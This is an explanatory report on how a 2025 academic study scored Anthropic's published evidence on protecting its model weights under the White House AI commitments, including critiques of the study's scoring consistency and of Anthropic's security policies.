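# Anthropic's Score on Model-Weight Security in the 2025 Study of the White House AI Commitments

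## What did the study measure, and how did Anthropic score?

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, received two of three possible points (67%) for the security of its model weights in a 2025 study of the promises that AI companies had made to the White House. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on whether their public documents showed that they had kept those promises. Most of the companies got no points for weight security, and none earned more than two from its documents. Anthropic received 24 of 30 points (80%) overall, and only OpenAI, with 25, scored higher.

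A model's weights are the numbers that its developer adjusts during training and that hold what the model has learned. A large model has many billions of them. A finished model is essentially a set of files containing these numbers, plus fairly standard code to run them. Training a large model is expensive, but copying the files costs almost nothing. Anyone who copies them can run the model on their own or rented machines, where the developer can no longer refuse a request, close an account or add a better filter. With some further training, they can also weaken the model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests. Once copies have spread, the developer cannot recall them.

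"Unreleased" weights include those of models already on the market. People who use Claude through a website or a programming interface (API) send text to a server and get text back. They never receive the weights, so the weights are still unreleased and could still be stolen.

Governments have also addressed weight security outside the White House commitments. Wang and colleagues point to the G7's code of conduct for AI developers, guidance from the US AI Safety Institute (a government body that tests AI models) and a 2025 executive order on AI infrastructure. They also cite a 2024 RAND Corporation report by Nevo and colleagues for the view that securing weights remains a clear challenge.

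### What the companies promised

The Biden administration secured the commitments in three rounds. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in July 2023, eight more companies followed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The eight commitments range from red-teaming (attacking one's own model to find its faults) to watermarking AI-generated images. They carry no penalties, and nobody set up a way to check whether the companies kept them. President Trump later rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but that did not undo the commitments.

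In the third commitment, companies promise to protect proprietary and unreleased model weights in three ways. They promise to limit access to "those whose job function requires it", and to run a "robust insider threat detection program" to detect when an employee or contractor is trying to steal, leak or misuse the weights. They also promise to store and work with the weights in an "appropriately secure environment", to reduce the risk of their release without the company's permission.

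This commitment is more concrete than some of the others, one of which includes "protecting children" without further detail, but it sets no fixed standard. The insider programme has to match the protection that a company gives its most valuable trade secrets, so the standard depends on the company's own practice. The phrase "appropriately secure" doesn't specify a level of security. Wang and colleagues complain that none of the eight commitments comes with conditions for satisfactory conduct, and they had to write their own before they could score any company.

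The researchers also had to decide which models to look at. The July 2023 text covered models more powerful than anything then available, and listed Claude 2 among the examples a new model would have to exceed. The September text covered models more powerful than the signatory's own best. The researchers chose each company's flagship model as of the end of 2024, which for Anthropic was the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

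### How the authors turned promises into points

Jennifer Wang, the lead author, was at Brown University. Her co-authors were Kayla Huang at Harvard and Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani at Stanford. They modelled the scoring on the 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index, a project led by Bommasani that graded AI developers on how much they disclosed.

The authors first divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each a yes-or-no test worth one point. They took the wording of each indicator verbatim from the commitments to stay close to what the companies had signed. Each commitment produced two to seven indicators, depending on its wording, and the one on weight security produced three. They scored 16 companies on all 30 indicators, for a total of 480 scores.

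A score of 1 means that the authors found a public document from the company that, in their judgement, showed it had done what the indicator describes. A score of 0 means that they either found nothing relevant or judged what they found insufficient. Anthropic missed one point on weight security for the second reason.

Wang and colleagues counted only documents that the companies themselves had published, excluding leaks, journalism and outside analysis. They considered this fairer because each company then controls its own score by deciding what to publish. But only the sixth commitment, on public reporting, obliges companies to publish anything, so a company could fully keep the third commitment, publish nothing about it and score zero. The authors acknowledge this, and also that a company may have good security reasons for not publishing.

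The study also set a cut-off date of 31 December 2024, so the scores, which came out in August 2025, were based on documents at least seven months old. Anything Anthropic has published or changed since the cut-off could not have affected its score.

The researchers first collected each company's main publications: blog posts, technical reports, model cards (the fact sheets that developers publish with a model), usage policies and safety frameworks. Then, for each of the 480 pairs of company and indicator, they used a standard question to ask Perplexity, an AI search service, what the company had done since the beginning of 2023 that might fit the indicator's text, and requested links. They reviewed the linked documents themselves and used Perplexity only to add to their own search. They had also considered search tools from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but judged Perplexity best at finding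 documents they did not already have. They reviewed hundreds of documents in all, but do not claim to have found every relevant one, partly because companies take pages down or place them several layers deep in their websites.

Two of the authors then scored all 480 pairs independently, and had to support every score with a source and a quotation. They agreed on 363, or 75.6%. Wang and colleagues call this "substantial agreement", which is a little generous because slightly more than half of the final scores are 1s, and two people assigning 1s at random at that rate would agree about half the time. The authors attribute most of the disagreement to vague wording in the commitments and uneven detail in companies' documents. All four authors discussed the remaining 117 pairs until they agreed on a score. They sharpened their criteria as disagreements came up, and published the final scores with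 a written justification for each.

### Anthropic's two points

The criteria for weight security are stricter than the names of the indicators suggest, mainly because general good practice earns nothing.

To earn the point for "Model weight cybersecurity practices", a company must have security controls specifically for protecting model weights. General cloud security or cybersecurity does not qualify. Anthropic earned the point, mainly for measures such as two-party control, which requires a second person's approval before anyone can access a sensitive system.

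To earn the point for "Insider threat detection program", a company must run such a programme for its models or AI services. Anthropic got this point too, because its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the published policy that ties its safeguards to how dangerous its models could be, indicates that the company has an insider risk programme.

Anthropic missed only "Limiting weight-level access to relevant personnel", which requires a company to restrict the weights to authorised people who need them for their work. Limits on access to data or code do not count. The scorers found access management in Anthropic's policy but nothing that tied it specifically to the weights.

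Anthropic lost its other five points in three areas. It got none of the three points for addressing society's greatest challenges, and it missed one point each for advancing privacy and for empowering its trust and safety team. It got full marks on red-teaming, information sharing, public reporting, third-party reporting of vulnerabilities, and watermarking. The scorers gave it all four watermarking points by default because it did not make models that generate audio or images.

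### How the other companies did

Only five companies' documents earned them any points for weight security. The table below lists these companies and Palantir, a data-analysis company whose score changed between the first version of the paper (August 2025) and the revised version (September 2025). The scores for individual indicators come from the revised version.

| Company | Cybersecurity for weights | Insider threat programme | Access limited by job | Score, first version | Score, revised version |
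|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 | 0 | 67% | 67% |
| Microsoft | 1 | 0 | 1 | 67% | 67% |
| OpenAI | 1 | 0 | 1 | 67% | 67% |
| Amazon | 1 | 0 | 0 | 33% | 33% |
| Google | 0 | 0 | 1 | 33% | 33% |
| Palantir | 1 (default) | 1 (default) | 1 (default) | 0% | 100% |
| Average of all 16 | | | | 17% | 23% |

Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI tie at 67%, but they earned their points for different things. Anthropic is the only company in the study with published evidence of an insider programme. Microsoft and OpenAI both describe secure research environments and a system for controlling access. OpenAI had written about an internal service called AccessManager, which manages staff permissions for sensitive resources, including model weights. The scorers found no similar statement in Anthropic's documents.

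So no company earned all three points from its documents, although for each indicator at least one company had published enough to earn the point. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that other companies could disclose more without weakening their security. That seems reasonable for disclosing that a safeguard exists, but less obviously so for disclosing how it works. Wang and colleagues also concede that complete openness about weight security could undermine it.

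Some companies scored zero despite selling or publishing something related. Salesforce sells insider-threat detection and Nvidia offers related services, but neither clearly stated that it uses such protections for its own AI models. Apple had published a good deal about Private Cloud Compute, its system for processing AI requests privately, but the scorers decided that none of it addressed weight security. For Amazon, they found a description of how it secures weights on its cloud platform, but nothing on insider threats specific to Nova, its flagship model.

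### Why the average is sometimes 17% and sometimes 23%

The versions of the paper contradict each other, and the revised version contains inconsistencies of its own. Nearly all of these discrepancies involve Palantir.

The weight security scores in the first version are consistent with each other. Three companies have two points each, two have one, and the other eleven, including Palantir, have zero. The total is 8 of a possible 48 points, or 17%.

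In the revised version's tables, Palantir has all three points. The authors explain that they gave it the points by default because, to their knowledge, it is not a frontier model developer (a company that builds the most advanced models). They had found no new evidence about its security. The added points raise the total to 11 of 48, or 23%, and leave ten companies at zero.

Wang and colleagues had some reason to treat Palantir differently. They argue elsewhere in the paper that it makes little sense to ask for tighter model-weight security from companies that largely do not develop models, and they had already treated watermarking the same way. But full marks by default is a strange way to record that a question does not apply, since it puts Palantir above every company that produced evidence. Leaving Palantir out would have given 8 of 45, or 18%. They also did not give the same default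 to Stability AI, which got zero although they note that it releases model weights openly, or to Meta, whose flagship in the study, Llama 3.3, anyone can download. A commitment about unreleased weights hardly applies to those models either.

The text of the revised version does not fully match its tables. The abstract gives an average of 17%, while the results section gives 22.9%. The introduction still lists Palantir among eleven companies at zero, and the results section still reports eleven companies at zero and none with full marks. Palantir's overall score is 36.7% in the text and 47% in the table, a difference of exactly three scoring points. Most likely, the text was not fully updated after a late change to those three scores. The statement that only Anthropic indicates the existence of an insider risk programme is still correct, even though Palantir also has that point, because Palantir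 received it by default without indicating that it had such a programme.

A shortened version of the paper, published in October 2025 in the proceedings of AIES, an academic conference on AI, ethics and society, has the same problem. In it, Wang and colleagues give 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the results, and again count Palantir among the eleven companies that scored zero. The short version has no company tables, so readers cannot work out from it alone where the 22.9% comes from. The average over all 30 indicators also differs between versions. It is 54% in the conference paper's abstract, 53% in the revised version's abstract, and 52% in the abstract on the conference's web page.

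Anthropic's score is 67% in both versions of the table and in the conference paper. It ranks joint first in the first version. In the revised tables it ranks joint second, behind Palantir, if one takes the default points at face value.

Anthropic's individual scores add up to 24 of 30, or 80% overall. The text of the first version mistakenly gives 83.3%, but that version's table has 80%, as does the text of both the revised version and the conference paper. One chart in the revised version shows 77% because it averages the eight commitment percentages, so a commitment with two indicators counts as much as one with seven.

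The study scored model-weight security on three yes-or-no indicators, so the only possible scores are 0%, 33%, 67% and 100%. The 75% that some secondary pages report for Anthropic cannot be right.

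## Which published security measures earned Anthropic two of the three points?

Anthropic earned its point for model-weight cybersecurity with a blog post from July 2023, and its point for an insider threat programme with its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). The post is largely advice to other companies and to governments, and Anthropic described its own measures there as work in progress. The policy requires an insider risk programme but does not report that one exists.

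### The measures in the 2023 post

Anthropic published *Frontier Model Security* on 25 July 2023, four days after signing the commitments. Its main recommendations are two-party control and two existing software standards: the Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) and Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA).

Anthropic compares two-party control to a vault that opens only when two people each turn a key. On a computer system, it means nobody has standing access to the most important machines. An engineer who needs to get in asks a coworker, gives a business reason, and gets temporary access. Anthropic wanted AI companies to do this on every system they use to develop, train, host or deploy their most advanced models.

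This mainly guards against a lone insider, who now has to persuade a colleague before getting near the weights. It also helps against outsiders, because a hacker who steals one employee's password gets an account that normally can't open the sensitive systems and still needs someone else to approve a request. It does much less against two employees working together, or a colleague who approves requests without reading them. An employee with a legitimate reason to be in the system could also copy files, and an attacker who finds a software flaw may not need anyone's approval.

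SSDF deals with flaws of that kind. It is a set of practices, published by the US standards agency NIST, for producing software with fewer exploitable weaknesses. The practices include protecting code from tampering, testing it before release and fixing problems found afterwards. A 2021 executive order led to federal purchasing rules based on them, and according to Anthropic, software companies invested heavily in meeting those rules to keep their government contracts. An AI company that follows SSDF should have fewer weaknesses in the programs that store, load and run its model weights.

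SLSA is about where software comes from. AI developers rely on many packages written by others, and an attacker who slips malicious code into one of them might get it running on the same machines as the weights without having to break into those machines. Under SLSA, the system that builds a piece of software also produces a record of the source code and build process it used. The company can check this record before running the software and refuse anything that doesn't match what it expects. The record is harder to forge at the higher levels of SLSA.

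Anthropic argued that both standards carry over to AI because producing and deploying a model is "almost identical" to building and deploying software. Together, the standards would give each deployed model a chain of custody that people could trace back to the company that developed it. That would help people check that a model is genuine, but it wouldn't stop a thief from running a stolen copy. Protection against theft comes from keeping an attacker's code off the machines.

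Both standards are general software practice, so they fit poorly with the study's criterion for this point, which excludes general cybersecurity practice. Wang and colleagues wrote that Anthropic was implementing the measures "with the specific aim of protecting model weights". Anthropic mentions model weights by name only once in the post, where it urges companies and governments to be ready to protect them, but it presents the whole post as a response to the risk of theft and misuse. The scorers' reading is therefore reasonable, if generous. Two-party control is the best support for that reading, since Anthropic wanted it on all the systems that would hold the weights.

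### Finished work, work in progress or advice?

Anthropic introduced the measures as recommendations that it was "in the process of implementing". Most of what follows is advice. Two-party control "should be applied" across the industry, and governments could make SSDF and SLSA a condition of their contracts and treat AI companies somewhat like operators of critical infrastructure. Only one later sentence concerns Anthropic's own use of the measures, stating that the company "is implementing" two-party controls, SSDF, SLSA and other best practices. Anthropic did not say that any measure was finished, give a completion date or list the systems covered so far.

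Wang and colleagues copied that tense into their justification ("Anthropic is implementing"), although their criterion asks for a company that "implements" security controls. The statement was 17 months old by the cut-off date, and they cited nothing newer to show that the work had gone ahead. Their evidence for OpenAI's point was firmer in this respect, since OpenAI had described secure research environments it had already created.

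Anthropic did present the post to others as an account of what it does. *Security controls including securing model weights*, part of Anthropic's answers to the UK government about its safety policies, refers readers to a blog post for the company's "views and practices". This is almost certainly the same post, because several sentences around the reference nearly repeat it. The label is accurate, since the post mixes views with practices, but it doesn't help a reader tell which is which.

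Later evidence suggests that Anthropic carried out at least part of the plan. Its 2025 report on the stricter ASL-3 standard listed two-party authorization systems among the company's security enhancements. The report came out after the cut-off date, so it could not have counted. It also does not show how far the company had got by the end of 2024, because an "enhancement" could be an extension of controls that had been running for a year or more, or the first use of them around the weights.

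The scorers could have found better support for this point in a document they were already using. The October 2024 version of the RSP defines Anthropic's Security Standards as measures to protect AI models, "particularly their weights", from unauthorized access and theft. This definition fits the criterion much more closely than the blog post does. It also applied to Anthropic's models at the time, including the flagship that the study assessed.

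### The insider risk programme

For the insider point, Wang and colleagues wrote that the RSP "indicates the existence of an insider risk program" under its ASL-2 Security Standard. They list *Frontier Model Security* as the source, but that can't be right. Anthropic published that post almost two months before the first RSP took effect, and its only mention of insiders is a remark that major technology companies use two-party control partly to reduce insider risk.

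Neither version of the paper lists the RSP in its references. The paper also cites the blog post for Anthropic's missing point on access, where it again discusses the RSP. Most likely, somebody reused the source from the cybersecurity point and nobody noticed. This doesn't make the score wrong, but anyone who follows the citation will find no insider programme. The slip is unfortunate because the paper asks companies for disclosures the public can verify.

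It also leaves some doubt about which text the scorers read. Anthropic lists two versions of the policy from before the cut-off date, one effective from September 2023 and one from October 2024. The term "ASL-2 Security Standard" matches the later version.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), the version in force at the cut-off date, sets security requirements in levels. ASL-2 is the baseline, meant to "likely thwart most opportunistic attackers". ASL-3 is for models that could, for example, significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use biological or chemical weapons. The policy's main text briefly summarises ASL-2, covering supplier reviews, physical security and secure design, but does not mention insiders in that summary. The insider risk programme is in the full standard, in an appendix, under the workforce requirements.

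Anthropic's wording suggests that it regarded the ASL-2 programme as already in place. It wrote in the present tense that all its models had to meet the ASL-2 standards. For ASL-3, which none of its models yet needed, it used the future tense and wrote that it "will implement robust insider risk controls". A requirement can exist on paper before anyone meets it, but if Anthropic was following its own policy, it already had the programme.

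That was enough for the scorers, whose criterion includes insider threat detection but omits the commitment's requirements that it be "robust" and match the protection of trade secrets. Anthropic's wording still differs slightly from the criterion, because a programme for insider *risk* might consist mostly of staff training and access limits, with little that would detect an employee who was already copying files.

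### Would the test applied to Meta have cost Anthropic its points?

Wang and colleagues refused Meta the insider point because Meta had stated an intention without showing that it had acted on it. They likewise gave Apple no credit for its plan to label AI-generated images in their metadata, because Apple had not shown that it was doing so.

Anthropic arguably should have lost the insider point too. If Meta needed evidence of implementation, Anthropic's own policy is not obviously such evidence, because it describes what the company has told itself to do. The scorers did not cite an audit or a description of the programme at work, such as who runs it or what it monitors. The wording of their justification also supports this argument, since "indicates the existence of" is a weaker claim than "implements".

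The opposing argument is that a rule in force commits a company to much more than a stated intention does. In the 2024 policy, Anthropic committed to keeping a Responsible Scaling Officer, whose duties include overseeing the policy and handling reports of violations. Staff could report violations anonymously, and the officer had to tell the board promptly about any that posed a material risk. If Anthropic had lacked an insider risk programme, it would have been breaking its own published rules, and its employees would have had a way to object. The study also relies entirely on companies' own documents, so even a detailed description of a working programme would have been Anthropic's own account.

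The second argument is stronger, at least for the insider point. The criterion covers only whether the programme existed, and the policy is evidence that it did, though it shows almost nothing about how good the programme was.

The cybersecurity point is harder to defend on the evidence the scorers cited. A measure that a company is "in the process of implementing" is further along than an intention, but a strict scorer would want to know whether the company ever finished it. One could defend the point by saying that partial implementation still counts, and that two-party control on even some of the relevant systems is a real safeguard. Wang and colleagues write that, where the commitments were vague, they gave credit for constructive steps that met a minimum standard of public accountability. They say this mainly about broad promises such as protecting children, but "appropriately secure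 environment" is vague enough for a similar approach.

If the scorers had applied the stricter reading only to cybersecurity, Anthropic's score would have fallen to 33%, the same as Amazon's and Google's. Losing both points would have left it at zero. The RSP could probably have justified the cybersecurity point too, because the ASL-2 standard was in force and directly concerned the weights. In that case, both points depend on whether a binding internal rule counts as evidence that a company does what the rule requires.

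### Which insiders must the safeguards stop?

The study assessed whether Anthropic had an insider programme, but not which insiders the company expected to stop. Anthropic has covered the latter mainly in its ASL-3 standard, and has changed its position since the study's cut-off date.

In October 2024, the ASL-3 standard covered threats from "internal employees", criminal hackers, terrorist groups and corporate spies. The main text excluded state programmes that specifically target the company, including by compromising an insider. A footnote also excluded "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning capable employees working for a foreign government. Anthropic promised to strengthen its protections against insiders as it prepared for the next level, ASL-4.

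On 14 May 2025, Anthropic amended the footnote to exclude insiders who are either sophisticated or state-compromised. The old wording excluded only those who were both highly sophisticated and compromised by a state. The change matters little for employees recruited by a state that is targeting Anthropic, since the main text had already excluded most such cases, but it matters more for employees acting on their own. The revised policy sorts employees by their access to model weights, so "sophisticated" depends more on a person's position than on their hacking skills.

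Anthropic called this a "minor revision". Critics disagreed, partly because eight days later the company applied the ASL-3 standard for the first time, to Claude Opus 4. To them, Anthropic appeared to have lowered a requirement just before it had to meet it. They also pointed out that outsiders don't know how many employees have the kind of access that puts them outside the standard. "Minor" may be fair if only a handful do, but if much of the engineering staff does, the exception covers a large part of the insider threat.

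Some of the later debate was about whether people Anthropic doesn't employ, such as staff and executives at the companies that run its data centres, count as insiders. If they do, the exception could be much wider than it looks. The policy suggests that they don't, because it deals with outside environments and suppliers separately from the company's own workforce. Another reply to the critics was that leaving an attacker out of scope means only that Anthropic can meet the standard without showing it could prevent a theft by that person, not that it wouldn't take such a theft seriously.

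The narrower promise is reasonable to defend, because some people have to work with the weights and it is very hard to guarantee that none of them could take a copy. Saying so is better than claiming protection that the company can't deliver. But Anthropic originally excluded state programmes because the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. That reason doesn't apply to a rogue employee, who could sell or give the weights to a group that the model would help a great deal.

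The amendment did not change the ASL-2 insider programme, so the basis for Anthropic's point remained. The White House commitment makes no exception for sophisticated insiders. It calls for a programme that detects threats, so the programme should still monitor employees whom Anthropic does not promise to stop under the ASL-3 standard.

Anthropic has since restructured the policy, introducing version 3.0 in February 2026 with the stated aim of making its decisions more transparent and accountable (Anthropic, 2026). Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, keeps the new structure. It is organised around recommendations for the whole industry, a "Frontier Safety Roadmap" for the company, and Risk Reports, with provisions for external review. The safety levels, once the core of the policy, are now covered only in an appendix of notes.

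In 2024, the evidence of an insider programme was a requirement in a security standard. Under the current policy, the more natural place to look for such evidence is a Risk Report, the latest of which came out in August 2026. Anthropic describes these reports as accounts of the risks it sees and its "state of preparedness" for them. If a report described actual preparations against insider threats in enough detail, it would address the objection that the scorers raised against Meta more directly than a rule can.

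## Why did Anthropic get no point for limiting access to its weights?

Anthropic missed this point because the scorers found access-management rules in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), but nothing that applied them specifically to model weights. That is a fair description of the version in force at the cut-off date, but it is wrong about the first version, which repeated the White House wording on weights almost exactly.

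In the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments September 2023* (2023), companies promise to treat unreleased weights as core intellectual property, which includes limiting access "to those whose job function requires it". Security engineers call this restriction the principle of least privilege. A company gives permission only to people whose jobs involve handling the weights, such as running training or maintaining the servers that hold them, and withdraws it when they change jobs. Most other employees never need the files. Even a researcher who studies a model's behaviour can often query it through an internal tool, as customers do through the API.

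A hacker could steal the account of anyone with access to the weights, or a spy could recruit that person, so giving fewer people access leaves attackers fewer targets. Two-party control and insider monitoring reduce the risk from those who still have access. However, the test sets no limit on how many people that can be. If half of a company's staff had jobs that involved the weights, the company could give that half access and still pass.

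### What had Anthropic published about access?

Anthropic's first RSP took effect on 19 September 2023, two months after the company signed the White House commitments. Its security commitments for ASL-2, the baseline level, included "limiting access to model weights to those whose job function requires it". The same sentence covers an insider threat detection programme and a secure environment for the weights, so it restates all three parts of the White House promise.

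In an appendix, Anthropic wrote that an insider risk programme "should tie access to job roles". It also called for strict rules on copying weights within the company's networks, and for storing them only on approved, restricted systems. The rules on copying matter because every extra copy needs its own access controls. Someone could steal the weights from a forgotten copy on a research server even if the original files were perfectly guarded.

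The October 2024 version, which the scorers probably used, is less explicit. Its ASL-2 workforce requirements still link access to job roles, but the sentence that does so doesn't mention weights. Anthropic wrote that it expected to include "weight access minimization and monitoring", but only under the stricter ASL-3 standard, which did not yet apply to any of its models.

The scorers cited only the July 2023 blog post for this zero, not either version. The post does contain an access rule, two-party control. That is in one way stricter than a rule based on job function, because even someone in the right job has to ask each time, but it doesn't limit who may ask.

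Two good arguments support keeping the zero. One is that Anthropic had replaced the 2023 policy by the cut-off date, so the explicit sentence was no longer part of its rules. The other is that repeating a promise is not evidence of keeping it. Otherwise, any company could earn full marks by copying the commitments into its own policy.

If the second argument held, Anthropic would also lose its insider point, which rests on a requirement in the same policy. The same sentence calls for an insider risk programme and ties access to job roles. The scorers accepted it as evidence of the programme but not of the access limits, partly because the insider criterion covers a company's models or AI services in general, while the access criterion requires a rule about weights.

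The zero is strict but defensible on the 2024 text alone, though Anthropic's security standards exist to protect its models, and "particularly their weights", so the access rules within them presumably apply to weights too. The case for the zero is weak if the 2023 text is included, because Anthropic had published a rule that named both the weights and the job requirement, and the scorers accepted old documents elsewhere, including the 2023 blog post. By the standard they used for the insider programme, Anthropic should probably have received this point.

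Anthropic could have avoided the argument by publishing better evidence of its practice. In its 2023 policy, it promised a fuller list of the ASL-2 measures it had implemented, to be released after a RAND report on securing weights. RAND published that report in 2024, but the scorers cited no such list from Anthropic. The list could have shown who was allowed to access the weights.

### The page that tracked Anthropic's commitments

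Anthropic also reported its actions on a web page, which MLex's *Anthropic publishes voluntary commitments hub in effort to spur standard-setting dialogue* describes as covering 72 promises the company had made over 16 months. Wang and colleagues praised the page as an example for other companies because it matched Anthropic's actions to its commitments. They added that having the page did not mean Anthropic met their standard for any indicator.

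A saved copy of the page, Anthropic (2024), includes an entry on "Cybersecurity and Insider Threat Safeguards", a title that closely follows the heading of the White House commitment. The entry covers security controls for AI model development, outside assessments and supplier checks in general terms, but has no rule about who may access the weights.

The most relevant statement is in the next entry, on security during external testing, where Anthropic wrote that it protects its models with two-party controls, "explicit per-user access validation" and logins that require more than one proof of identity. Per-user validation means the system checks whether each person has permission, rather than trusting everyone on the company network. Unlike the blog post, this statement describes controls already in use, and it would have supported Anthropic's cybersecurity point better. However, it does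 not mention weights or job roles, so it falls short of the access criterion as the scorers read it.

It is also unclear whether that wording was online by the cut-off date. Anthropic dated the page 19 November 2024, but the saved text mentions the Anthropic Economic Index, which the company launched in February 2025. At least part of the text is therefore newer than the page's date.

In March 2025, news outlets reported that Anthropic had removed the Biden-era AI commitments from the page. Anthropic said that it remained committed to them, that the page still reflected its work on them, and that it would add a section showing where that work matched the commitments.

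The saved copy lists the White House AI commitments fourth among eight sets of promises, but no entry lists them under "Related Commitments". Despite its title, the entry on cybersecurity and insider threats lists only the G7 code of conduct there. Anthropic may have removed the references and later restored only the item in the list of promises, but the copy alone isn't enough to confirm that.

The removal came too late to affect Anthropic's score, and it did not release the company from its promises, but it made them harder to check. The saved page does not directly explain how Anthropic limits access to weights under the White House commitment. Wang and colleagues praised the page without mentioning the episode, although their paper came out months after the removal. The page remained, and Anthropic (2025), an update from 28 August, still introduces it as an account of how the company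 is meeting its voluntary commitments.

### Did the scorers apply the same test to every company?

Evidence from their own documents earned Google, Microsoft and OpenAI the point for limiting access to model weights. The table compares that evidence with the evidence the scorers rejected from Anthropic, Cohere and Inflection.

| Company | What the cited access controls covered | Point |
|---|---|---|
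| OpenAI | Sensitive resources, including model weights | 1 |
| Microsoft | AI technology, with logs of access requests | 1 |
| Google | Production services | 1 |
| Anthropic | Access management in its security policy | 0 |
| Cohere | Cloud infrastructure and sensitive tools, limited by role | 0 |
| Inflection | Data and code | 0 |

OpenAI's point is the easiest to defend, because its AccessManager service was already working and explicitly covered weights. The scorers don't mention job functions in their summary, but such a service is meant to control which employees can access a resource.

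Microsoft's evidence is less specific. Wang and colleagues credited the company with strong identity and access controls on its AI technology, and with logging access requests to spot unusual or unauthorised ones. They mentioned neither weights nor job roles in their justification. AI technology presumably includes the weights, but the scorers did not make that assumption for Anthropic.

The context may have helped Microsoft. Its statement comes from an update prepared for the 2023 UK AI Safety Summit, and the UK government had specifically asked companies about securing model weights, so a reader of the whole document might reasonably connect the access controls to the weights. Inflection's evidence also came from its response to the UK government, but the company said it restricted access to data and code, which gave the scorers a clearer reason to deny it the point.

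The scores for Google and Cohere are the hardest to reconcile. The scorers gave Google the point based on a general document about how it protects its production services, the live systems that run its products. Cohere had stated that access to its cloud infrastructure and other sensitive tools was "limited to authorized employees who require it for their role", which is very close to the White House wording but doesn't mention weights. The scorers refused Cohere the point because securing cloud infrastructure "is not equivalent to securing access to model weights". The same objection seems to apply to securing production services.

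No single standard seems to explain all of these results. If evidence has to name the weights, OpenAI passes, but Google and Microsoft appear to fail. If general controls on the systems that hold the weights are enough, Google and Microsoft pass, but Cohere should too, and Anthropic has a good claim to the point. The scorers may have wanted a description of current practice rather than a rule. That would explain Anthropic's zero but not Cohere's, because Cohere had described its current practice.

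The underlying documents may contain details that the scorers left out of their one-sentence justifications. But outsiders need the published justifications to check the scores, and on this indicator they don't show consistent treatment. The scorers were also somewhat careless elsewhere in the same row. Wang and colleagues justified Meta's zero on access by writing that the company intended to implement insider threat detection, a reason they had evidently copied from the previous indicator.

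Denying the point to IBM and Amazon is easier to justify. IBM sells a product for managing privileged accounts, but had not clearly disclosed that it uses such controls in training its own Granite models. The scorers found no evidence that only staff who need access to the models Amazon trains have it.

Anthropic's zero looks harsh beside the points Google and Microsoft received. The scorers could have fixed the inconsistency either by giving Anthropic a point or by taking points away from the other two, so it doesn't prove that Anthropic deserved one.

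### Would Anthropic's later disclosures earn the point?

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its ASL-3 standard and published a report on the protections it had activated. The report described more than 100 security controls, including two-party authorization for access to model weights. This was much closer to what the scorers wanted than anything they had cited from Anthropic, because it described a control in use and specifically mentioned the weights.

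Anthropic had outlined some of this approach in its first RSP, in 2023. Under ASL-3, staff were to reach weights "via managed interfaces rather than direct downloads", so an engineer could start a training run or test a model without holding a copy of the files. The policy also called for central storage of sensitive weights, approval by more than one person, and telling employees that the company monitors their interactions with weights. These were plans for future models, whereas the 2025 report covered protections for a model already on sale.

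Two other measures in the report protect the systems around the weights. Binary authorization allows only approved programs to run on a machine, so an attacker who gets malicious software onto an employee's computer may be unable to run it. Stricter change management makes it harder for one person to alter important systems without someone else's review.

The report's most distinctive measure limits how fast data can leave the secure systems where the weights are stored. Anthropic calls this egress bandwidth control, and it works because weights are very large files. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, would take up two terabytes. Sending that much data takes about four and a half hours at one gigabit per second, and more than 18 days at ten megabits per second. Ordinary text answers are tiny by comparison, so a company can restrict outgoing traffic heavily without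 cutting off its customers.

The limit gives the security team time to notice a theft and block it. It also works against an employee with legitimate access, which a rule based on job function cannot do. But a thief could compress the weights, accepting some loss of quality, or send them in small pieces through several routes. The company also sometimes has to move whole models between data centres, so it needs exceptions to the limit, and those exceptions need protection too. Anthropic described its controls as preliminary and expected to lower the limits over time.

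Egress control would not count toward the access indicator, because it restricts what can leave rather than who can get in. Two-party authorization probably would count. A very strict scorer could object that a second person's approval doesn't prove the first person needs the weights for their job, but Anthropic's evidence would then be about as specific as OpenAI's, which the scorers accepted.

By 2026, Anthropic had moved its account of weight security into its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it uses to comply with SB 53, a California law on the most advanced AI models. On its tracking page, *Voluntary Commitments*, as saved in July 2026, Anthropic wrote that the framework covers "how we protect model weights". SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow such a framework, including its measures for securing unreleased weights against theft by outsiders or staff.

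The legal duty makes the framework stronger evidence than a voluntary policy, because Anthropic can face fines for not doing what it has published. But the duty doesn't settle whether Anthropic restricts access to its weights, since a company could comply with the law while describing its weight security only in general terms. To earn the point on the scorers' strict reading, Anthropic would still need to state that only people whose work requires the weights can access them.

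## How much does the score say about the actual security of the weights?

Anthropic's 67% is weak evidence of how hard its weights would be to steal. Anthropic earned the score by publishing acceptable evidence of two safeguards. The model behind the score, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell under the baseline ASL-2 standard, which Anthropic designed to stop opportunistic attackers, but not organised criminals or foreign governments. Anthropic would have earned the same two points with a more ambitious standard.

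### Published safeguards and working safeguards

The study did not test any company's security, so a company could earn points for describing safeguards that worked badly and lose points for not disclosing good ones. Wang and colleagues warn that signing a voluntary commitment can create an illusion of action. Publishing a description of a safeguard can create the same illusion.

The wording of the commitments makes it easier to meet them with weak measures. In Transformer's 2024 article *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, the independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman noted that most companies technically met most commitments but often did so weakly. Google, Microsoft and Meta, for example, paid outsiders to report flaws but excluded jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its safety rules. An insider threat programme could be similarly weak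 and still pass a yes-or-no test.

Asking the companies directly helps only a little. They may reveal things they haven't published, but their answers are still their own account. Wang and colleagues describe an earlier attempt by Melissa Heikkilä of *MIT Technology Review*, who contacted the first seven signatories in 2024 and got answers from six.

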